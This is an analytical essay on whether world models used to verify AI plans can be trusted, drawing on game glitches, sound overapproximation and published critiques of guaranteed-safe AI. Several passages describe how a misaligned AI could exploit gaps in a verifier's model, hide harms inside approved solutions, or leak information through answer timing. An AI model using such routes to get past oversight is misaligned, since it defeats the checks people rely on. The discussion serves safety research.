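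Tran and Yu (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, tested individual decisions by agents that learn to move objects with a simulated robot arm. Each agent has a quick learned policy and a planner that searches the world model for something better, starting with 256 candidate sequences. For 500 decisions from each of 18 saved agents, the researchers ran the policy's choice and the planner's choice from the same simulator state. When the model rescored the planner's choices, it still rated 91 percent of them above the policy's, but only about 33 percent turned out better in the simulator. That figure counts ties as failures, so it does not mean that two thirds of the planner's choices did worse than the policy's.

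A longer comparison, in which the researchers ran each method for 50 steps from 1,800 restored states, shows the damage more directly. Following the planner every time turned 25 of the policy's failures into successes and 31 of its successes into failures, a small net loss. The researchers then added a gate, which lets a plan through only if its predicted advantage is more than twice the variation in the model's predictions when it replays the policy's own actions. With the gate, planning turned 44 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures. Tran and Yu acknowledge that the gate can't detect an error shared by all the model's predictions, because it measures only how much they vary.

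These experiments mostly concern false benefit, because they record whether the agent got the return it expected, not whether it broke a safety rule. Research on driving comes closer to missed harm. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFER* that a planner which picks the highest predicted value tends to choose manoeuvres that the model overrates, and that records of competent driving contain very few crashes. A model trained on those records therefore has the least data on the outcomes that a safety specification is meant to prevent.

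They stage failures in simulation, using half-trained agents and scripted disturbances, and an expert program labels each moment with what the car should have done. The world model learns from these crashes to predict the probability of a collision, and the planner subtracts a penalty for that risk from each manoeuvre's score. This should reduce the harm the model fails to predict, but a large enough gain elsewhere in the score can still outweigh the penalty. A guarantee needs a limit that rules out a manoeuvre however well it scores otherwise.

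### Who gains from a missed harm

A harm missing from the world model can't raise a plan's score, so an optimizer that uses only that model won't favor a plan because of the harm. It may still choose the harmful plan if the plan scores well for another reason. For example, if the model contains no black ice, taking an icy bend at full speed saves time with no predicted danger. Harder search therefore makes missed harm more likely where danger and reward go together, as they often do in driving, but the optimizer has no particular tendency to find it elsewhere.

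The case is different for an AI that can predict the world more accurately than the model. If such an AI has a goal that its specification forbids, it can look for a plan that the model rates as safe but that the AI expects to have the forbidden result. It would choose the plan for the harm that the model fails to predict, and any benefits that the model wrongly predicts would be useful only for making the plan look worth approving. The people who used the *Seaquest* trick seem to have believed it was genuine, whereas this AI would be like a runner who knew about the emulator bug and submitted the run anyway, hoping that nobody would check it on a real Atari.

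Evidence that trial-and-error search exploits simulators does not show that any AI will deliberately exploit errors in a world model. To do that, an AI would need a more accurate picture of the world than the model provides, a goal that conflicts with the specification, and some understanding of what the verifier checks. If those conditions hold, experiments in which agents find errors by chance will underestimate the danger.

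Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, limits the scope of the approach in the reply *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. It is meant for AI systems that could greatly help people who want to cause large-scale harm, but that are not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This excludes an AI whose physics is better than the model's, but not one that knows an ordinary fact the modellers left out, such as that a certain road floods in spring.

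Ammann also discusses an AI that hides dangerous effects inside a solution that passes verification. The proposed defence is to require proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, so it can pass on at most one bit of information. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, the designers could instead limit how much choice the AI has among acceptable answers. The model could still miss harms, but it would be much harder for an AI to deliberately choose a solution that causes them. This defence suits problems with a single right answer better than driving, where thousands of slightly different paths are acceptable.

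### Checking predictions during operation

A world model makes predictions about something outside itself, so a runtime monitor can check them against sensor readings and hand control to the backup if the two disagree.

Games contain no separate prediction of where a character will be that could turn out false. A programmer could add a check for states that should never occur, such as Mario standing inside a brick, but that check would compare the game with the designers' intentions.

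A monitor can catch a world model's errors while the system is running. Suppose engineers train a network to model the rules of chess and then prove, relative to that model, that a chess program cannot lose within the next *n* moves. Learning the rules is much easier than learning to play well, so the model could be very accurate, and statistical methods could bound the fraction of positions where it is wrong. The program might still steer towards one of those positions, but the engineers can also use a monitor to compare each move with the model's predictions during the game. If the network never learned the en passant rule, which lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares to land beside it, the first such capture will contradict the model, and the monitor can stop the program.

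By then the pawn is gone, which is tolerable in chess, but with a physical system we need some assurance that it can still recover. Ammann describes one design for this, the black-box simplex architecture, which combines an advanced controller, which can be an AI that nobody understands, with a conservative baseline controller. The verifier shows only that, over the next two steps or so, the system stays in states from which the baseline controller could bring it back to safety, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. When the advanced controller is about to leave that region, the baseline controller takes over.

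This makes the proof much easier, since it covers only a couple of steps at a time and not the whole future. It also relies heavily on the model's predictions of what is recoverable. If the model overestimates the tyres' grip, the car may already be going too fast for the baseline controller when it takes over. A monitor that compares actual with predicted grip could catch the error sooner, provided the car brakes or turns gently enough beforehand to reveal it.

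Hatfield-Dodds objects that a real guarantee would need no monitor. This is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", since a proof that held in the world would leave the monitor with nothing to find. Ammann admits that the model may be wrong, presents the monitor as an additional layer of defence and denies that the approach promises complete safety. The objection is weaker against the design itself, because a proof with a known weak point and a check on that point is still better than the proof alone. But anyone who relies on the combination needs to justify not only the proof but also the expectation that the monitor will detect the error and that the fallback will work in a world that has just departed from the model.

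Time sets a further limit. Let t_detect be the time from the model's first relevant error until the monitor notices it, t_recover the time the fallback then needs, and t_harm the time from the error until the harm is beyond repair. The monitor helps only if

t_detect + t_recover < t_harm

A table-tennis robot meets this condition easily. Ammann mentions one from Google DeepMind that trained in a simulation where three extra springs represented the bat's soft rubber. Nobody has proved a bound on the error of that approximation, but a monitor could detect the ball leaving the bat at the wrong angle, and the robot would only lose a point. In the traffic situations that Qu and colleagues study, a late or wrong decision cannot be undone, and the crash may come less than a second after the first sign of trouble.

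For some harms, t_detect is longer than the whole operation. Suppose the world model for a DNA synthesizer wrongly classes a dangerous sequence as harmless. The machine makes the sequence, and the temperatures, flow rates and finished product all match the predictions, so the monitor detects no error. The model's error is about what the molecule does in a human body, where the machine has no sensors. An AI that knew about the error and wanted its plan approved would have a strong reason to prefer a plan like this one.

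## Time steps, finite numbers and shortcuts taken for speed

A runtime monitor can be too slow or lack a sensor in the right place, so it matters which errors a world model contains. According to the kinds conclusion, these errors will resemble the errors in games. Many of the best-known glitches come from the ways engines save computation. An engine divides time into frames and represents positions with a limited set of numbers partly because finer divisions would take more computation, so it makes little sense to judge the discreteness of games separately from their need for speed.

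### Skipping a wall

Suppose a point is moving straight at a wall 10 cm thick, and the engine computes its position 60 times a second, checking each time whether it is inside the wall. At 6 metres per second, the point moves exactly 10 cm between checks, so at least one computed position falls in the wall. At any higher speed, the point can be in front of the wall at one check and behind it at the next, and the engine never registers a collision.

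Whether the point gets through depends on where it starts. If the starting distance is random, the chance above 6 m/s is 1 − 6/*v*:

| Speed | Distance per frame | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 2.5 cm | 0 |
| 6 m/s | 10 cm | 0 |
| 7 m/s | 11.7 cm | 14% |
| 12 m/s | 20 cm | 50% |
| 20 m/s | 33.3 cm | 70% |

A tester who walks into the wall at 1.5 m/s won't discover that it can be passed through, however many times they try. At 7 m/s, the tester gets through about one time in seven, but an optimizer that can choose its starting position to the centimetre gets through every time.

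Game programmers call this error, which comes from the time step, tunneling. *Simulation*, part of the manual for the 2D game physics engine Box2D, describes a remedy. The engine sweeps each moving shape from its old position to its new one and looks for the first moment of contact. By default it does this only for collisions with things that never move, such as walls. It skips the sweep between two moving objects "to keep performance reasonable", so they can still tunnel through each other. A programmer can mark a fast object as a "bullet", which adds the sweep against other moving objects but not against other bullets.

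### Parallel universes in *Super Mario 64*

*Super Mario 64*, released in 1996 for the Nintendo 64, stores Mario's position as floating-point numbers, which can hold fractions and very large values. To find the floor beneath him, the game first converts his position to 16-bit integers, which run only from −32,768 to 32,767. Fans have reconstructed the game's code, and Super Mario 64 Source's *surface_collision.h File Reference* shows this conversion in the functions that find floors and ceilings. The same file sets the level boundary at 8,192 units. Positions the player is meant to reach therefore fit well within the 16-bit range, and the conversion loses only the fraction.

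The number wraps around if it falls outside the 16-bit range. Ukikipedia's *Parallel Universe*, an article on a wiki about the game, gives the example of a coordinate of 40,000, which becomes 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536. The floor check treats positions *x* and *x* + 65,536*k* as the same for any whole number *k*, so it finds the level's floor again every 65,536 units in both horizontal directions, even far out in empty space.

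Players call these copies parallel universes. Forward and colleagues describe the conversion as part of the game's collision checks generally, but according to Ukikipedia it applies only to the checks for floors and ceilings. The checks for walls and objects use Mario's original floating-point position, so he can run across an invisible copy of the level that has no walls or enemies.

Mario needs enormous speed to reach a copy of the level. The game splits each frame of his movement into four quarter steps and cuts the movement short if one of them would put him out of bounds. These checks should make tunneling rarer, but if Mario's speed is a multiple of 4 × 65,536 = 262,144 units per frame, every quarter step lands on a copy of the level and passes the check. Forward and colleagues estimate that a player would have to build up speed for 12 hours, using other glitches. One way to do this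 is to long-jump backwards, because the game limits Mario's speed only in the forward direction.

The conversion was a reasonable shortcut as long as Mario stayed near the level, and the speed limit helped keep him there. Both were adequate for ordinary play, and players needed a gap in the speed limit to expose the flaw in the conversion.

Finite precision can also cause errors well inside the intended range. Suppose a program stores positions to one decimal place and speeds to two. An object at 10.0 moves right by 0.06, and the program rounds its position to 10.1. It then moves left by 0.03 twice. Each time the result is 10.07, which rounds back to 10.1. The movements add up to zero, but the object has shifted by 0.1.

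Something similar happens to a rolling log in *Super Mario 64*, as Dustin Bailey reports in *Behold, a Super Mario 64 player discovered that a 34-frame loop repeated*. The game stores the log's speed more precisely than its position, and a player called Sjmhrp found a loop of inputs that makes the log drift by about two thousandths of a millimetre per second. Moving it as far as it will go takes 2.8 million repetitions over 36 days. Sjmhrp played a few cycles and used a script for the rest. Nobody has found a use for the drift, but it shows that an error far too small to notice in one frame can become large if a plan repeats it.

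### Entity limits

Games also limit how many enemies and items can exist at once. The engine has a fixed number of slots for them, and when the slots are full it may not load the next one. This avoids slowing the game down, since the engine updates everything in the slots every frame. Forward and colleagues attribute 9 of their 237 glitches to such limits, a category they created because the public catalogue of software weaknesses had no equivalent. In *Super Mario Bros.*, full slots can make a piranha plant in level 8-4 invisible or make power-ups disappear.

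Ordinary programs run out of resources too, but they usually slow down or refuse new requests. A game keeps running with part of the level missing, and speedrunners use this to avoid enemies and get past barriers. A world model with the same design would be dangerous. If a driving model has room for 32 nearby road users and ignores the 33rd without reporting an error, a verifier could approve a plan in which the car hits that road user.

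### Jakobi's minimal simulations

Researchers who evolved robot controllers in simulation met these problems in the 1990s, and some tried to stop the optimizer from exploiting the inaccurate details. In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved neural networks to steer a small two-wheeled robot around obstacles and towards a light. They based their simulation on measurements of the real robot and varied the amount of random noise in it. Networks that evolved with a realistic amount of noise behaved almost the same on the real robot as in the simulation. With far too much or too little noise, evolution could find strategies that scored well in the simulation but could not work outside it.

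Jakobi took the idea further in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997). The designer of a "minimal simulation" models only the few interactions between robot and environment that the task requires. The simulation needs other details to run, but the designer doesn't try to make them accurate, and the program varies them at random from one trial to the next. A controller that relies on one of these details does well in some trials and badly in others, so evolution tends to discard it. The program also varies the modelled interactions a little, because the designer's figures for them are never exact. These simulations were crude and quick to run, yet controllers evolved in them worked on real robots. One turned its robot at a junction toward the side of the corridor where it had earlier passed a light.

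A designer could shift the timing of the frames at random, so that no starting position gets through the wall every time. At 7 m/s the trick would then succeed in only 14% of trials, and evolution would probably select against it. At 20 m/s it would still succeed in 70%, which may be better than any legitimate route. The designer would also have to suspect that the timing matters. As with the randomized fireballs in Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* experiment, noise reduces the average reward from exploiting an error, but a proof has to cover the trials in which the exploit succeeds by chance.

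### Models that allow too much

A sound overapproximation replaces the random variation with every possibility at once. Let R_W(p, t) be the set of states that the world could be in at time *t* if somebody carried out plan *p*. There can be many, because of wind, friction and so on. Let R_M(p, t) be the set of states that the model allows. The model is a sound overapproximation if

R_W(p, t) ⊆ R_M(p, t) for every plan p and every time t

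In words, anything that can happen in the world can also happen in the model. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) call this property reachset conformance in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Let *U* be the set of unsafe states, and suppose the verifier shows that R_M(p, t) shares no state with *U* at any time. R_W(p, t) lies inside R_M(p, t), so it shares no state with *U* either, and the plan is safe in the world.

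The argument does not depend on how the plan was found. An optimizer might have tried a billion plans, read the model's code and chosen the plan about which the model is vaguest. If that plan could cause harm, the world could reach some state in *U*. That state would also be in R_M(p, t), so the verifier would reject the plan. The optimizer may still pick a plan whose benefits are smaller than the model predicted, but there are no missed harms for it to find.

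According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), safety properties carry over from the model to the real system if and only if the model includes every state the real system can reach. If the model excludes even one such state, a specification could forbid exactly that state, and a plan could satisfy the specification in the model but violate it in the real system.

Specifications about the order of events need more than this. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a pendulum that a disturbance pushes to the left or the right, and that stays on that side for the next step. A faulty model might have the pendulum always switch sides at the second step. The model and the real pendulum both allow left and right at each step, so the inclusion holds. But the specification "the pendulum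 never stays on one side for two steps" is true in the model and false of the real pendulum. To support such specifications, the model must be able to reproduce every whole sequence of real outputs, which usually means allowing still more behaviour.

### Padding the wall

A model can meet the inclusion condition while checking positions only 60 times a second. If the point from the first example can never go faster than 20 m/s, it can travel at most 20/120 = 0.167 m in 1/120 of a second, and every moment is within that time of the nearest frame. Discs with a radius of 0.17 m around each computed position therefore cover the point's entire path, including any swerve or bounce between frames. If none of the discs touches the wall, the point doesn't touch it either.

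Checking the discs against the wall gives the same answer as checking the positions against a wall padded by 17 cm on each side. Every crossing puts at least one computed position inside the padded wall, so the sampled check is now sound. About 12 cm of padding would be enough to stop the point from passing all the way through. The other 5 cm are needed to catch a point that enters the wall and comes out on the same side between two frames.

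The padding also makes the model reject some safe paths. The wall is now 44 cm thick, so a safe path that runs 10 cm from its original surface fails the check. A doorway 80 cm wide shrinks to 46 cm, and a gap of 30 cm closes completely. Since the padding is half the distance that the point can travel per frame, checking 600 times a second would reduce it to 1.7 cm but require ten times as much computation.

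Corona Labs, in its manual for a game engine that uses Box2D, also advises programmers to make walls "extra thick" if they turn off the sweeping check. The manual gives no formula, and no thickness always works without a guaranteed top speed. The proof for the padded wall likewise depends on the limit of 20 m/s, since at 27 m/s the point could jump even the padded wall. Players of *Super Mario 64* found a gap in that game's speed limit. Designers of a safety proof therefore have to prove the speed limit as well, or take it from something reliable, such as the maximum power of a motor.

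For most machines no such simple calculation exists, so engineers fit the padding to measurements. Lützow and colleagues did this for a car brake on a test bench. They added uncertainty terms to ordinary equations for the brake's pressure and torque, then calculated the smallest amount of uncertainty that would cover every measurement from six braking tests, including tests of a wet brake and a corroded one. The resulting model also covered two further tests that they had held back. Without the uncertainty terms, no single set of equations predicted all the tests well, because friction depends so much on temperature and surface.

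A model fitted in this way comes with a statistical guarantee. If engineers fit *n* parameters to *m* tests, the expected probability that the model covers a new case is at least

1 − n/(m + 1)

With six parameters, a 99% guarantee requires 599 tests. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that their eight tests are far too few for practical use. The guarantee also assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning roughly that it comes from the same mix of situations. All eight tests used the same pressure command, so the guarantee doesn't cover a controller that pumps the brake. This matters a great deal when an optimizer chooses the plan, because it may choose one unlike any that was tested. A proof that the inclusion holds for every plan still applies however many plans the optimizer searches, but an estimate based on typical plans can fail.

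### Proofs need simple models too

World models for safety proofs have to be simplified too, perhaps even more than games that must meet a deadline of 16 milliseconds. An engine computes one next state from one present state, whereas a verifier has to account for every state the system might be in and every disturbance that might act on it. Dividing each of 12 variables into 100 values gives 10²⁴ combinations. Lützow and colleagues note that exact reachable sets can be calculated only in special cases, so verifiers enclose them in simpler shapes. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff add that people typically make a model tractable by dividing states and inputs into discrete values or by allowing more behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a more abstract model may be easier to verify but less accurate.

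So world models built for proof will contain approximations, and many will be discrete. What matters for safety is whether somebody has bounded the error and put it on the safe side. Each of the game shortcuts has a version that does this:

| Shortcut | Effect in a game | Safe version | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking positions at intervals | Fast objects pass through walls | Pad obstacles by the distance that an object can travel in half an interval | Narrow gaps close |
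| Storing positions in a small range | Distant positions count as being in the level | Treat any position outside the range as unknown | The verifier rejects plans that leave the mapped area |
| Rounding | Small movements fail to cancel out | Widen the set of possible positions by the largest rounding error at every step | Uncertainty grows with the length of the plan |
| Limiting the number of objects | Extra objects disappear | Treat space that the model isn't tracking as occupied | The verifier rejects plans that pass through crowded areas |

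The safe versions serve a different purpose, but they don't necessarily take much more computation. Checking whether a coordinate fits into 16 bits, for example, takes a couple of comparisons. A game needs approximations that look right most of the time, because a player would find it odd if Mario stopped in mid-air in front of every wall, and occasional errors in the player's favour do little harm. A verifier can use approximations that are wrong most of the time, provided that they are never wrong in the plan's favour.

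*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the same distinction using the words "accuracy" and "exactness". A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate if it does, even though the model gives no exact value. The distinction is sensible, but a model can be too vague to be useful. If a model allows every possible outcome, it is sound, but every plan fails verification against it, including the plan to do nothing. Lützow and colleagues prove that sound models of a system's parts combine into a sound model of the whole, but the combined model is typically vaguer than a single model fitted to the whole system. People disagree about whether a model of something as open as city traffic can be both sound and precise enough for any useful plan to pass verification.

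Safe approximations also have to account for the computer that runs the system, because researchers have used rounding to defeat neural networks that had passed verification.

Some proofs avoid time steps altogether. Suppose a car is at distance *d* from a wall and moving towards it at speed *v*, and its brakes can always slow it by at least *b* metres per second every second. The car needs at most v²/2b metres to stop. Define its margin as

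d − v²/2b

While the car brakes at exactly *b*, both terms shrink at the same rate, so the margin stays constant. If the car brakes harder, the margin grows. A car that starts braking with a positive margin therefore never reaches the wall. The margin stays positive at every instant, so there are no gaps between frames for an optimizer to use. Engineers call a function like this margin a barrier function. Time steps matter again when a digital controller decides when to brake. It reads its sensors at intervals, so the margin has to include the distance the car can cover between readings.

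Researchers want to extend such methods to much larger systems. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, runs a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, lists moving "from discrete to continuous state spaces" as an aim. The programme is meant to produce a modelling language for systems that combine discrete control with continuous motion, as almost any machine with a computer in it does. If the programme succeeds, world models will depend less on dividing the world into steps. But Ammann also notes that such systems, when controlled by neural networks, are too large and entangled for techniques designed around discrete, hand-written programs, so the pressure to simplify will remain.

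### Whether the same kinds of error will appear

The conclusion about kinds of error holds for only some world models. Time steps, rounding and limits on objects can cause much the same errors as in games in any simulator whose designers have not bounded those errors. Long time steps did so in Cheney's soft-robot simulator. A black-box simulator could have similar faults that nobody can see in its code, and expert auditors could miss them in a written model.

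If a model has a proof of soundness, a plan can't succeed in it by skipping through a wall or landing on a copy of the floor, because the proof covers those cases. The dangerous errors would be in the proof's assumptions, such as a top speed that a car exceeds when it rolls downhill. Poor approximations cause the verifier to reject good plans.

The kinds of error can differ a good deal even between games in the same series. Forward and colleagues attribute half of the glitches in *Super Mario Bros.* to problems with input and data representation, a group that includes overflowing numbers and entity limits. In *Super Mario 64*, released eleven years later, that share was 5%, while errors of timing and state had risen from 28% to 54%. The researchers suggest that Nintendo's programmers had gained experience and better tools, while the code had grown from about 8,000 lines to more than 600,000.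 Since the mix changed this much within one series from one company, a list of Mario glitches is a poor guide to the errors in, say, a probabilistic program about traffic.

The most common cause in all four games, accounting for 32 of the 237 cases, was the game failing to clear something from an earlier state. If a hammer kills Mario while he is climbing a vine in level 5-2 of *Super Mario Bros.*, he restarts the level still climbing, although the vine is gone. Neither discreteness nor speed causes this kind of mistake, so a world model could contain one even if it ran on an unlimited computer with exact numbers. For example, a driving model might waste time by treating a lane as closed after the roadworks have ended, or cause a fatal crash by treating a lane as open because it was open yesterday.

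## Games are closed programs and the world is not

A driving model can treat a closed lane as open even if its programmers made no mistake, because the roadworks may have begun an hour ago. Outside events like this hardly ever affect Mario. A system is closed if every cause of its next state is in the program's memory or the player's inputs. The engine function *F* describes such a system, since it takes only the state *s* and the inputs *u*. A physical system needs a third term:

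x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Here *x* is the state of the part of the world being modeled, *u* is what the AI does, and *w* is everything else that affects the next state, such as the weather, other people or a loose bolt, and nobody has a complete list of these.

### Causes from outside the program

Consoles are physical objects, so even games are only approximately closed. During a *Super Mario 64* race in 2013, a runner called DOTA_Teabag saw Mario shoot up to a higher part of the level for no apparent reason. The player pannenkoek2012, who analyzes the game in detail, found that changing a single bit of Mario's height would produce the same jump. According to Hackaday's *Cosmic Ray Flips Bit Assists Mario 64 Speedrunner* (2021), the stored value went from C5837800 to C4837800 in hexadecimal, which as floating-point numbers are −4,207 and −1,051.75. The bit is in the number's exponent,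 so the change divided the value by four and lifted Mario by about 3,155 units.

The leading theory is that a cosmic ray, a fast particle from space, flipped the bit. Hackaday leaves the question open. Electrical noise or faulty hardware might also have flipped it, though either would rarely change just one bit. The cause could also be an undiscovered glitch, which would put it inside the program, but nobody has claimed the $1,000 that pannenkoek2012 offered for reproducing the jump.

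A Hackaday reader quotes an IBM estimate from the 1990s of about one such error per month for every 256 megabytes of memory. The Nintendo 64 has 4 megabytes, so a console would have an error about once in five years of running. Since that memory holds about 33.5 million bits, this particular bit would flip about once in 180 million years. If all 32 million consoles sold had run constantly, it would have flipped in one of them every five or six years. Most consoles are switched off most of the time, but many other flipped bits would have looked just as strange, so the theory is more plausible than it sounds. If it is correct, speedrunners can't use the jump, because no sequence of inputs causes it.

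Players can deliberately use some causes from outside a game. In February 2021 a runner called JCog finished *Paper Mario*, another Nintendo 64 game, by first playing *Ocarina of Time*. JCog used a glitch in *Ocarina of Time* to write code to the Expansion Pak, a memory add-on for the console, then swapped the cartridges quickly so that the memory would keep its contents. GameSpot's *Paper Mario Speedrunner Skips Straight To Credits* explains that *Paper Mario* ignores the add-on when it starts up, so the code stays in place. A second glitch then makes the console run the code, which leads to the end credits. The first run took 54 minutes 22 seconds, and Nintendo Wire (2021) reports a later one of 26 minutes 12 seconds.

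Somebody could read every line of *Paper Mario*'s code without learning what the add-on would contain. We can make the game closed again by counting the add-on's contents as part of its starting state, but only if somebody thinks to include them.

A console's age and temperature can also affect how it runs a game. 404 Media's *Super Nintendo Hardware Is Running Faster as It Ages* reports that the console's audio chip, designed to run at 32,000 Hz, seems to speed up over the years. Alan Cecil, who runs a robot that plays tool-assisted speedruns on real consoles, collected more than 140 measurements from owners. The fastest chip ran at 32,182 Hz, about 0.6% too fast. Cecil also left a console in the freezer overnight and found that the chip's speed had changed. That speed affects how quickly the chip exchanges data with the main processor, so it may also affect how long games take to load.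 Cecil expects the difference to be less than a second over a human's run, but a tool-assisted run can fail if an input arrives one frame early.

Still, treating games as closed works well enough for many tool-assisted runs to replay correctly on real consoles. For safety, deliberate interference is a bigger concern than ageing chips or stray particles. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems by compromising physical properties of the hardware. Such attacks can succeed even if the proofs are flawless, because a proof about a program ordinarily assumes that the machine will run the program as written.

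Their remedy is to extend the proofs down to the hardware. Engineers would start with simple components, such as sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof from physics that it meets its specification and a way to reveal failure or tampering. They would then combine these components into larger verified systems. The proofs would give a reason to treat the computer as closed, but they would need a world model of the hardware that covers effects such as heat, ageing and radiation.

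### The argument from the easier case

The programmers who wrote *Super Mario Bros.* made up the rules of its world, could read the whole program, and had very little outside interference to worry about, yet players found dozens of glitches. People who model a road or a power grid did not make up the rules, can't look them all up, and have to judge which outside causes matter. The argument is that they will therefore miss more than the game's programmers did.

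Most differences between games and world models weaken the comparison, but the world's openness seems to strengthen it by making the modellers' task harder. This supports the existence conclusion, that complex world models contain unknown errors, and a version of the frequency conclusion, because a harder task should lead to more errors in world models than in games.

But this argument assumes that both groups make equally strong claims. A game's programmers have to specify exactly what happens next, and can't answer "somewhere around here" or "unknown". The console has to draw something on the screen, so the engine must compute one next state for every state and every combination of buttons, including states the programmers never imagined.

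A world model can be an overapproximation, which is sound as long as the possibilities it allows include what actually happens. Modellers who know less about their world than Nintendo's programmers knew about Mario's could therefore still make fewer errors by claiming less.

Suppose a car is about to pass a woman standing 2 metres from its path. If a game's code keeps all pedestrians on the pavement, the engine will mispredict every pedestrian who steps out. A world model can instead allow her to run in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, so she needs at least 0.67 seconds to reach the car's path. If the brakes respond instantly and slow the car by 7 metres per second each second, it can lose 4.7 metres per second in that time. A car travelling at up to about 17 km/h can therefore stop before she reaches its path. The verifier can then prove, without predicting what she will do, that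 the moving car won't hit her.

The proof fails at 50 km/h. To allow that speed, the modellers would have to assume more about the pedestrian, for instance that adults on the pavement do not suddenly dash into the road. That assumption is usually true, but it could be false in this case.

A model like this can also cover causes that nobody has listed. Suppose the modellers allow the brakes to slow the car by anything from 1 to 7 metres per second every second. That range may cover black ice, wet leaves, spilled diesel and worn tyres, because the model only has to include their effect on braking. However, allowing for that range lowers the highest speed that the verifier will approve for passing the woman from 17 km/h to 2.4 km/h, which is slower than walking. If the brakes fail completely, the car will still do something that the model rules out.

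So glitches in games, the easier case, do not show that a world model must contain dangerous errors. It is still unclear whether modellers can limit their claims enough to be right and still produce a useful model.

### The dispute over open domains

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the critic Andrew Dickson, who argues that proofs will at best concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software was free of certain design errors, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that a short circuit or a bad transistor would not stop the software. Dickson adds that a proof about the world needs detailed data about starting conditions as well as a good model.

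Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but offers three ways to make them useful anyway.

The first is nondeterminism, which means leaving some things undetermined, as in the example of the woman on the pavement. A model can leave probabilities undetermined too. It might put the chance that the driver ahead will brake between 70% and 95%, and the verifier would then have to check the plan for every value in that range. Ammann argues that such a model does not need complete data about starting conditions, because it does not have to predict exact outcomes. But it still needs some data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even with perfect physics we could not work out whether a molecule is toxic to humans, since that depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to observe.

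The second is partial abstraction, which means modelling only the processes the specification depends on. Dickson claims that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating a whole human body at the molecular level. Ammann replies that this would be necessary to predict how many times a patient will cough, but not to guarantee that the virus cannot infect anyone. For that guarantee, one could pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the outer membrane of human cells, and model whether the two can interact in a way that lets the virus in. Each interaction involves a patch of membrane only about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect a human. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, because they enter cells too.

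The example shows how a narrow question can make an enormous model unnecessary. It replaces the body with a finite list of proteins, so the guarantee depends on that list being complete and on the virus having no other way in. The guarantee also covers only infection, and some molecules are poisonous without being infectious. Ammann presents the plan as illustrative and says parts of it are too hard for current capabilities.

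Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a simpler approach in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesizer can't make any others. This is much easier to prove because software can check whether a sequence is on the list, although the machine would also have to resist physical tampering. Only the board's choice of sequences depends on biology, and the proof doesn't cover that choice.

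Ammann's third answer is to restrict the domain. The approach suits areas where the science is well understood and small disturbances do not quickly grow into large ones. Ammann sees promise in power grids, supply chains and research management. Chatbots are a poor fit, as is anything that depends on individual behaviour, unless it involves so many people that their behaviour averages out. Each application might be narrow, but the same methods could produce many of them.

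Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper and declined co-authorship, objects that the case for the approach keeps shifting. Advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible, but say it matters because we need rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI, which is not confined to such domains. Hatfield-Dodds concedes that these claims often come from different people, but calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be feasible without being vacuous, or too vague to imply anything useful.

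The first objection is fair against anyone who uses both arguments. A guarantee for a power grid would be valuable, but it would do little about an AI that talks to millions of people. Ammann replies that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile person or AI could do elsewhere. If so, that is a reason to make society more resilient, but it doesn't show that the AI itself would be safe.

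The second objection is harder to judge. What counts as "non-vacuous" depends on the task, and a 17 km/h limit might be acceptable for a delivery robot but not for an ambulance. Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration project and was willing to lose a bet over it. Another commenter thought it unfair to call the approach vaporware less than a year after the paper came out.

Human psychology is a difficult test case, and one commenter asked how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of it. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from manipulation by fewer than *N* bits, combined with Ammann's proposal that each approved answer carry at most one bit. The second commenter also pointed out that the AI might send more information through how quickly it answers each question or how much energy it uses. Relying on the one-bit limit means assuming that the answer is the only channel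 between the AI and the reader, much as *Paper Mario*'s programmers seem to have assumed that nothing in the add-on could matter.

### Assumptions in every safety method

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. One of their replies is that a model can include the probability that it is itself wrong. If that probability is at most ε per step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps should be safe in the real world with a probability of at least

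(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000 per step and the plan has 1,000 steps, this comes to about 90%. The calculation depends on having a value for ε. In a closed system, testing or analysing the program could provide one. In an open system, ε also has to include interference from causes the modellers have never seen, and past data may be a poor guide to how often that will happen.

Another of their replies is that an AI can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that good enough world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because an AI needs to predict what will happen along the path it has chosen, and can correct its mistakes as it goes, whereas a verifier needs a model that holds for every plan it might approve. The AI's knowledge might also be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can audit.

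Their most general reply is that every method for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong. Someone who tests an AI before releasing it, for example, assumes the world will resemble the tests. A world model at least makes such assumptions explicit. Ammann adds that it isn't clear that guaranteed-safe AI needs more assumptions than other approaches, or more contentious ones.

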